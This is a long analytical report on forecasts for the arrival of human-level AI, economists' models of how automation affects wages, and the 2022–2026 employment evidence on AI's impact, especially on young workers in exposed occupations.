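Patel's argument starts from mathematics. Models could barely solve school competition problems in 2024, and two years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks models are even better suited to AI research. Mathematicians mostly value new concepts, which AI has seldom produced, whereas an AI company just needs a training method that works and can get a long way by persistently combining existing ideas. The comparison is weaker for testing results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a company may need thousands of chips for weeks to test a new training method properly.

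Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself through software alone. With a fixed stock of chips and data, better AI might find more efficient ways to use them, which would produce still better AI, and so on. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will more likely than not produce years of progress within months at some point in the next three years, while Erdil puts the chance at 10% to 20%. If the gains from software soon ran out, further progress would depend more on building chip factories and power stations. They agree that even Erdil's figure is high enough for governments to need a plan.

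### How past forecasts turned out

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The public and superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most. AI experts did somewhat better. Todd expected faster progress than most, but still predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on growth or employment by now.

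The heads of AI companies tended to be too early instead. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions. Four had failed, three of them from company heads. Elon Musk, for example, had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd is more lenient, finding that what these leaders expected in six months usually happened in six to 18. Both findings can be right, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss. A year's delay matters much less to a government that needs five years to prepare than it does to an investor.

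*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was too early on most measures but closer than many of its critics. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. Revenue, however, grew faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

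Researchers have also expected sudden leaps that did not come. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that AI might handle eight-hour software tasks by August 2025. Progress sped up but did not leap, with the length of task that AI could complete doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically.

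Forecasters revise their dates often, and sometimes abruptly. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed hardly anything in August, and the large shift came less than three months later. Hassabis's forecast shortened steadily, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and by October he said two to three.

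Company leaders have seen models the public has not, but they also have reasons to predict early dates for human-level AI. Investors pay more for a company they expect to transform the economy, and talented engineers want to work there. Leaders may also have reasons to understate progress, because faster research can trigger stricter safety commitments or attract regulators.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document, where it said AI had plausibly more than doubled the speed of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in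 July. A government that relied on the public version would have underestimated how uncertain the company was, though this does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

### How much the date matters

How much the date matters depends on how long a government needs to prepare. Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and turned it into a testing institute within months. Setting up a regulator with legal powers takes longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. Reforming a benefit system can take longer than either. British ministers announced Universal Credit, which merged six benefits, in 2010 and planned to finish by 2017, but officials were still moving people onto it in 2025.

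Suppose a new regulator takes four years to set up and a reformed benefit system takes ten. The table shows when a government would have to start each one to finish by the time human-level AI arrives.

| Human-level AI arrives | Latest start for the regulator | Latest start for the benefit reform |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2024 | 2018 |
| 2035 | 2031 | 2025 |
| 2050 | 2046 | 2040 |

Whether human-level AI arrives in 2028 or 2035 matters a great deal for the regulator, because it is too late to start work on one that would be ready by 2028, but the government has years left to start on one for 2035. The difference matters less for the benefit reform, which it is too late to start for either date. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, ministers will have to use existing institutions and programmes, for instance by giving a testing institute more staff or extending unemployment payments.

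These deadlines assume that a government needs both the regulator and the benefit reform when human-level AI arrives. It may need the regulator sooner, because AI could become dangerous in cyberattacks or biology before it matches people at everything else. But it may not need the benefit reform until later, because firms take time to adopt new technology. If large job losses came five years after human-level AI, a reform begun in 2027 would be too late for an arrival in 2028 but in time for one in 2035.

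An official can plan for several possible dates instead of choosing one. If the three years seemed equally likely, a regulator started in 2027 would have a two-in-three chance of being ready in time, and one started in 2032 would have a one-in-three chance. Starting early mainly costs a few years of salaries, unless the regulator also writes rules that soon become outdated. Someone who accepts LEAP's median of 2050 has a better case for waiting, but that median still leaves an even chance that human-level AI comes sooner.

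## What economists expect for jobs if AI matches human workers

Economists would still disagree about how human-level AI would affect jobs even if forecasters agreed on when it would arrive. In some of their models wages rise forever, while in others they fall below what a person needs to live on. Most of these models share one theory of automation. They differ mainly in their assumptions about the tasks machines cannot do, the number of machines, and the supply of everything else.

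### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The theory treats a job as a bundle of tasks. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, for instance, AI leaves some of a nurse's tasks unchanged, helps with others, takes over a few and creates new ones. AI might write up a patient's notes on its own, but somebody would then have the new task of checking them.

Automation affects wages in three ways. Firms need fewer people for the tasks that machines take over, which pushes wages down (displacement). Machines also make products cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Finally, new technology creates new tasks for people.

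New tasks give less reason for optimism about jobs if AI reaches human level. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks work into very small units, close to basic functions of the brain, and argues that new jobs only recombine them, so an AI that can do all the units can also do the new jobs. Prompt engineering, for example, means deciding what one wants, writing an instruction, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before chatbots.

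### A worked example

Imagine an economy of 100 workers that makes only one product, a basket of goods. Each basket requires one unit of each of 100 tasks, and a worker can do 100 units a day. With one worker on each task, the economy makes 100 baskets a day and each worker earns one.

Engineers then build machines that do 60 of the tasks as fast as a worker, at a cost of 0.2 baskets per machine per day. The workers spread over the other 40 tasks, with 2.5 workers on each, so output rises from 100 to 250 baskets. This requires 2.5 machines on each of the 60 automated tasks, or 150 machines, which cost 30 baskets. If machines are plentiful enough that their owners cannot charge more than cost, 220 baskets remain for the workers, or 2.2 each.

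With only 60 machines, some workers have to keep doing tasks that machines could do. The 100 workers and 60 machines together make 160 baskets. One more of either would add one basket, so each worker and each machine earns one basket.

Now suppose engineers automate the last 40 tasks. With 900 machines, the economy makes 1,000 baskets a day. An extra machine still adds one basket, so its owner can charge one basket. No firm will pay a worker more than it would pay for a machine that does the same work, so the wage falls from 2.2 baskets to one.

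The wage could fall further if something else ran short. If there were only enough land to make 1,000 baskets, a machine beyond the 900th would add no output. Competition would push the price of a machine down to its cost of 0.2 baskets, and the wage would fall to the same level. Landowners would receive the other 800 baskets.

| What machines can do | Number of machines | Baskets made per day | Daily wage, in baskets |
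|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 60 tasks | 60 | 160 | 1 |
| 60 tasks | Just over 150 | 250 | 2.2 |
| All 100 tasks | 900 | 1,000 | 1 |
| All 100 tasks, with land scarce | Just over 900 | 1,000 | 0.2 |

### A small estimate from 2024

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* reaches this figure by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. In an article for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu wrote that AI could meaningfully affect about 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within a decade, and that businesses were gaining about 14% from generative AI tools. Multiplying these two figures gives roughly 0.64%.

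In the worked example, this is like giving five of the 100 workers a tool that makes them a seventh faster. The estimate assumes that AI remains about as useful as it was in 2024, and Acemoglu thought doctors would need much more reliable models to gain much. If AI affected twice as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the same method would give about 2.6%. The estimate is not evidence that human-level AI would have a small effect, because it did not forecast the effects of AI at that level.

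### The race between automation and investment

To study what happens as machines approach the last tasks, Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do harder tasks each year. Workers stay scarce only if there are more than Φ/(1 − Φ) machines per worker, where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. When machines can do 60% of tasks, the threshold is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 machines per worker, which is why the 100 workers in the example needed 150. The threshold rises to nine machines per worker at 90% and 99 at 99%. Wages therefore depend on whether investors can build machines fast enough to keep up with automation.

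Korinek and Suh simulated four cases of automation. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks always remain, wages and output both grow by about 2% a year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last case, machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

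Faster automation can benefit workers, up to a point. With the paper's illustrative numbers, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take on 9% of the remaining tasks each year, but they collapse if the rate stays above 18%.

The outcome for workers depends most on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. Korinek and Suh think there may be one, because the human brain has finite computing power. Human-level AI would, by definition, have reached that limit for intellectual work. Workers would then depend on physical tasks that robots still could not do, or on tasks that society chose to keep for people.

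Scarce resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even with slow automation. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument. The last row of the table illustrates it with a wage of 0.2, which would be too low for a person who needs half a basket a day to survive.

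But AI could also automate research, which might raise the productivity of everything, including workers. Korinek and Suh find that this could make wages rise again even after they collapse. They do not model automated research and scarce resources together, so they cannot say which effect would be stronger.

### Why wages might stop growing without disappearing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI could do every kind of work given enough computing power, though automating all of it might not be worthwhile. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely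 to them.

Either way, a worker's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing a lawyer for a day takes $300 of computing power, no firm will pay the lawyer more than $300 for that day. This limit eventually stops rising, while the economy keeps growing as people build more computers. As a result, even though wages do not fall towards zero, they make up a share of national income that does.

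Fortune (2026) reported that the chapter predicts most human work will not be automated, because it is not important enough. The chapter calls this only an "intriguing possibility". If all work turned out to be bottleneck work, AI would do some of every kind.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they did not, some of them could set up a separate economy without AI and earn their old wages there. In the worked example, 100 workers can always make 100 baskets on their own, so as a group they never have to accept less. The argument holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, the breakaway workers have to rent it, and AI companies can outbid them. Restrepo accepts this, but thinks workers' losses would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if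 total wages rose, an individual accountant could still earn much less than before.

The fall in labour's share of income could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the computers in the economy can perform about 10²¹. That is equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so computing capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. But the fall could happen sooner than this comparison suggests, because AI can do some valuable work with much less computing power than a brain.

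The speed of the change depends on whether computing power or software limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting only for better software, one advance could cut the wages of a whole profession at once. People whose tasks AI still cannot do might earn very high wages until the next advance.

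### Comparative advantage and the human touch

A common reply to fears about wages is that people would still have a comparative advantage in something. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery. Similarly, even if AI were better than people at everything, its owners might use it for drug research and leave bookkeeping to people.

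This is a good argument that some work would remain, but it gives little indication of what that work would pay. If an hour of a chip's time is worth $1,000 in drug research, a firm might pay a person a good wage to keep the books. If chips become so plentiful that an extra one is worth only $2 an hour, the firm will not pay the bookkeeper more than $2 for work the chip could do in an hour. The optimistic version depends on computing power staying scarce relative to its valuable uses.

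Restrepo adds that, in trade theory, a very large country that trades with a small one may produce both goods and set their prices, rather than specialise completely. AI could eventually be like the large country, doing the same work as people and setting the price of that work.

People may also prefer to get some services from other people. Fans still pay to watch humans play chess, although computers have been better at it for decades. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. But holding back automation to protect wages sacrifices a growing amount of output. In one simulation, a government that did so eventually gave up nearly all the output the economy could have produced.

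Restrepo is less confident that the preference would last. A patient who insists on a human therapist today might not if an AI were always available and as skilled as the world's best therapists. Priests may be safer, since many worshippers value a priest's humanity for its own sake. There would also have to be enough such jobs. If millions of former office workers tried to become therapists, they would push down each other's wages.

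### A model of the years to 2030

These theories mostly concern the long run. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy only to 2030 and includes the time displaced workers spend looking for jobs. Anthropic, which published the paper, has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effects. The table uses the figures in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

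| Scenario | Share of tasks AI is used for by 2030 | Extra GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | Little changed |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% | Nearly 12% |

The modest scenario involves about the same share of tasks as Acemoglu's estimate, but its gain is more than twice as large and comes in less time. The two gains are not strictly comparable, since GDP can also grow when firms buy more equipment.

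In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. Tabarrok (2026) emphasises in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that workers' total income stays about the same, because 45% of an economy 1.32 times as large is about 60% of the original. But with so many people out of work, fewer workers share that income.

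### What economists forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses people's forecasts instead of a model. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The paper calls the economists "leading", but only two came from the group the team had set aside for well-known economists such as Nobel winners. Most of the others studied growth and technology, or AI.

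Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Economists gave this a 39% chance on average.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. They gave this 47%.
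- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. They gave this 14%, compared with 13% from superforecasters and 18% from the public.

Karger and colleagues asked what would happen to the economy in the rapid scenario, where AI is close to human level and robots are capable too. One of their main measures was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The richest tenth of households held 71% of wealth in 2023, and growth had averaged 2.4% a year. The table gives each group's median forecasts for this scenario, with brackets showing the range from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th.

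| Group | Participation in 2030 | Participation in 2050 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Wealth of the richest tenth in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 59% | 55% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 80% |
| AI experts | 60% | 54% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 59% | 55% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 75% |
| Public | 61% | 58% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 80% |

Labor force participation would fall even without rapid AI progress, because the population is aging. Economists expected it to be 59.2% in 2050 in the slow scenario, and about four percentage points lower in the rapid one. Among some 270 million American adults, that difference is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs.

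In the rapid scenario, economists expected unemployment to be only 6% in 2050. The two forecasts are compatible because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. A government that watched only the unemployment rate could miss most of the change.

Economists were much less sure about labour force participation than their median suggests, with a range of 45.5% to 61% for 2050 in the rapid scenario. At the bottom of that range, the labour force would have about 46 million fewer people than if participation had stayed at its 2025 level.

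### Insight or anchoring?

These forecasts are modest for a world where AI outperforms people at most things. Economists most often explained this by saying that firms take decades to adopt new technologies, as they did with electricity. They also pointed to shortages of power and chips, an ageing population, trade wars, and industries where the need for human labour would still limit output.

The worked example supports the last point, because automating 60 of the 100 tasks raised output only 2.5 times, even with unlimited machines. People still had to do the other 40. Todd also found that forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on growth or employment have been right so far.

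But slow adoption explains the forecasts for 2030 much better than those for 2050. By 2050, firms would have had about 20 years to adopt AI that was already better than people at most tasks. Growth of 3.5% is about 1.5 points above what economists expected for 2030 in the slow scenario. In the worked example, an extra 1.5% a year for 25 years would multiply output by about 1.45, the same as if machines took over 31 of the 100 tasks. The example ignores ageing and falling participation, which would reduce growth, but 31 still seems low.

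The forecasts for particular kinds of work are harder to defend. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers. Yet economists expected white-collar jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, almost the same share as in 2025. Superforecasters expected 16% and AI experts 18%.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have anchored too much on the past, because the survey prominently displayed historical data beside the questions. All the groups saw the same kind of charts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A better test would have shown the charts to only half the respondents.

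Economists might not change their forecasts much if they expected faster AI progress. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, which average about 2.5% when weighted by the probabilities economists gave. Raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 60%, with 30% for moderate and 10% for slow, increases the average to only about 3.0%. The survey ended before the mathematical results and the METR assessment of autumn 2026, so the 14% may well be out of date, but updating it alone would make little difference.

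Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed more about AI's economic effects than about how fast it would improve. In the growth forecasts for 2030, disagreement about effects within a scenario accounted for 16% of the total variation, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The finding partly follows from the modest forecasts, since disagreement about which scenario will happen has little effect on the overall forecast when expected growth is similar in all of them. Some respondents may also have imagined more capable AI than others did under rapid progress.

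In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel winners, signed an open letter warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes the letter's warning of "large-scale job displacement". The letter says only that this "could" happen, so someone could sign it and still expect labour force participation of 55% in 2050. Economists in the survey gave rapid progress a 14% chance and, if it happened, saw about a 10% chance that participation would fall below 45.5%. Multiplying these gives about a 1.4% chance that rapid progress would take tens of millions of Americans out of the labour force. If rapid progress instead has a 60% chance, the result is 6%.

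## What employment data show so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have about four years of employment data in which to look for AI's effects. The main studies have found no general loss of jobs to AI. Several have found that American employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI does well, but economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

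### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these clients from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study ranked occupations by exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or help with, and divided them into five groups.

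Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. If young people's employment in the exposed jobs had also risen by 10%, 110 would now hold them for every 100 in 2022. The actual figure is 89, which is 19% lower. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

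Firms seem to have reduced their number of junior programmers by leaving vacancies unfilled rather than dismissing people. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI did not leave or lose them more often than before, but firms hired fewer newcomers, so a search for AI's effects in layoff figures would have missed the change. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The decline also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model Claude mostly hand tasks over or work through them with the model. Employment of young people fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists people, especially for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better able to replace knowledge people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to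 offer, than what they learn on the job.

### Chatbot users in Denmark

Occupations differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, so a better test would compare people who use AI with similar people who do not. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to government records of each worker's pay and hours. They then compared changes in users' and non-users' pay and hours since ChatGPT's release.

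The researchers found no difference, and could rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after the release. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Still, in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided both tools and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. In workplaces with active chatbot initiatives, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output.

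Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark, as in the United States. But it had fallen no more at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at firms that didn't. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that firms stop hiring graduates after adopting AI.

The Danish records don't rule out an effect of AI. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon, whether or not it has adopted AI yet. A firm that has never used AI might also hire less because it has lost customers to one that uses it well. Firms also don't adopt AI at random. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, points out that firms use AI where they expect the highest returns, and that a shortage of workers can itself lead a firm to invest in it. The records also end in December 2024, so they cannot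 show what effect more capable AI agents have had since.

### Graduates and the wider economy

Two American studies published in September 2026 seem to disagree about recent graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by five percentage points and initial earnings by 13% for graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates went into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points, but they still found no significant increase.

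Both can be right, because a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed but probably earns less than expected. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also covers all recent graduates, so a large loss in a few subjects might barely show in it.

Averages for the whole workforce may hide even more. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the mix of occupations, reasoning that the share of workers in vulnerable jobs should shrink if AI is automating work at scale. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as broadly stable. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear effect on employment.

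This stability is compatible with the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP records, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19% shortfall in young workers' jobs in those groups is about 1% of all employment at these firms, which would be very hard to see in the national mix of occupations, though it matters a great deal to people leaving university.

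The shortfall is larger in office work as a whole. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported a November 2026 estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Roughly half of the missing jobs are therefore jobs that employers never created. The estimate depends on the trend, which comes partly from the 2010s, when borrowing was unusually cheap and technology firms grew quickly. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026) listed AI as only one cause of the decline, along with companies correcting for excessive hiring during the pandemic and trying to streamline.

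Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is affecting hiring. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two thirds of the Texas firms that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas surveyed in May used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. In a second article for the bank, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (2026), Smith concludes that generative AI has probably reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

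By contrast, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Workers may have become more productive, but average pay can also rise when firms stop hiring beginners. If an office has eight people on $80,000 and two juniors on $40,000, average pay is $72,000. If the juniors leave and aren't replaced, the average rises to $80,000 without anyone getting a raise.

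### What exposure scores measure

Most of these studies depend on a score for how exposed each occupation is to AI. The most widely used scores come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, *GPTs are GPTs*. People and the model GPT-4 rated the tasks listed for each occupation in an American government database, counting a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed. By this measure, 19% of American workers are in occupations where at least half the tasks are exposed.

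An occupation can have the same high score whether or not its jobs disappear. If translators can work twice as fast, customers might buy the same amount of translation from half as many translators. Or they might start translating documents that used to be too expensive, and employ as many translators as before.

Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe several other problems with these scores in *AI Exposure Scores*. The scores reflect what a model could do in early 2023, but researchers still use them to study 2026. They treat a job as a list of separate tasks and leave out much of what connects those tasks, such as judgement and trust. They also depend on the rater. When Yin and colleagues applied the same rules using three newer models, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix physical and mental work.

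Different exposure scores can lead to opposite conclusions from the same survey. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who used the government's monthly household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations. They got broadly similar results with several scores. But Lund and colleagues describe a study by Dominski and Lee that combined the same survey with a score reflecting newer models and found higher unemployment and lower employment in exposed occupations. The two studies also covered different periods, so the choice of score may not be the only reason their results differ.

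The payroll study is less vulnerable to this problem than many other studies because Brynjolfsson and colleagues only needed to rank occupations, and they found a similar pattern with five other scores. The ranking can still be wrong if newer models have become useful in jobs that GPT-4 could hardly help with.

Researchers can improve on scores for what AI could do by counting what people do with it. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) introduces "observed exposure", which is higher when people use AI at work for a large share of a job's tasks, particularly if they automate those tasks. This measure is more relevant to employment, but because it is based on one company's product, it can miss work that people do with other products. It also detects use only after people have adopted AI, so it gives less warning than those scores.

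### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about other changes in the same period. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing is expensive. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Many offices had moved to remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners.

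Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by allowing for other differences between occupations. The table compares young people's employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records back to 2018.

| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
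| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, but this test is not conclusive. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms. The gap also kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall, which is better evidence that rates do not explain it.

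Education matters much more, since allowing for it halves the gap. With all three factors included, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or demand for graduates fell for some reason other than AI, the lower figures are closer to AI's effect. But if AI is particularly good at what universities teach, allowing for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Exposed occupations also did worse among jobs that few graduates do, which suggests education is not the whole explanation.

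The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains part of the decline since 2020. By the middle of that year, exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the others, compared with 2018 and 2019. They have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss, which only reversed the boom, came by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. That timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but the Brookings article also describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations were already falling faster than others in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. A firm that stops advertising in the summer may not have fewer employees until the following year, so some of the later decline could have a cause that predates ChatGPT.

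Researchers also disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounted for much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat this with payroll records and found that the link remained after accounting for remote work. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to whether people could do a job remotely.

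The ADP firms may not represent the whole country, either, because they are larger than average and their workers are in more exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources nearly agree in professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ sharply in education, health and public administration, because in the survey, exposed jobs for young people in those sectors grew faster than others. Some graduates who would once have joined a bank may have gone to a hospital or a school instead. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its survey also account for part of the difference.

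In a summary of their paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. They also report that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. Their view that AI probably plays some part is reasonable, because the age pattern and the link with automation are hard to explain by interest rates alone. However, AI's contribution could be anywhere from small to most of the gap.

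Companies' explanations for job cuts are little help in measuring AI's effect on employment. Companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, or hide its role to avoid bad publicity. A firm that stops hiring usually doesn't have to explain why. Counts of "AI layoffs" therefore include some cuts that AI did not cause and leave out most of the hiring it may have prevented.

### Evidence about human-level AI

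Even perfect employment data would be weak evidence of whether human-level AI is close. In the earlier example of an economy with 100 tasks and plentiful machines, wages fell only once machines could also do the last 40 tasks. Just before that, the economy had full employment and the highest pay in its history.

Stable employment figures are compatible with both early and late dates for human-level AI. The decline in hiring young people is also not a sign that human-level AI is near, because an AI system that can write routine code or answer simple letters could reduce junior hiring and still be unable to run a project.

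Employment can also lag well behind what AI can do. EconoTimes reports an estimate by Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, that about ten people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work. If Furman is right, the council's staff size is a very poor measure of AI's abilities. Hiring freezes also reduce employment gradually. If firms stopped hiring 22-to-25-year-olds but dismissed nobody, the youngest of those already employed would take almost four years to leave the age group.

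The data are more useful for judging how quickly improvements in AI affect jobs. In the ADP records, the shortfall among young workers grew by only four percentage points in the year to June 2026, while AI improved a great deal. So far this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow, but it does not show that adoption would stay slow if AI could do the work of adoption.

### Observations that would settle the dispute

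Researchers could distinguish AI from other causes by watching what happens next in a few places.

| What to observe | If AI is the main cause | If other causes dominate |
|---|---|---|
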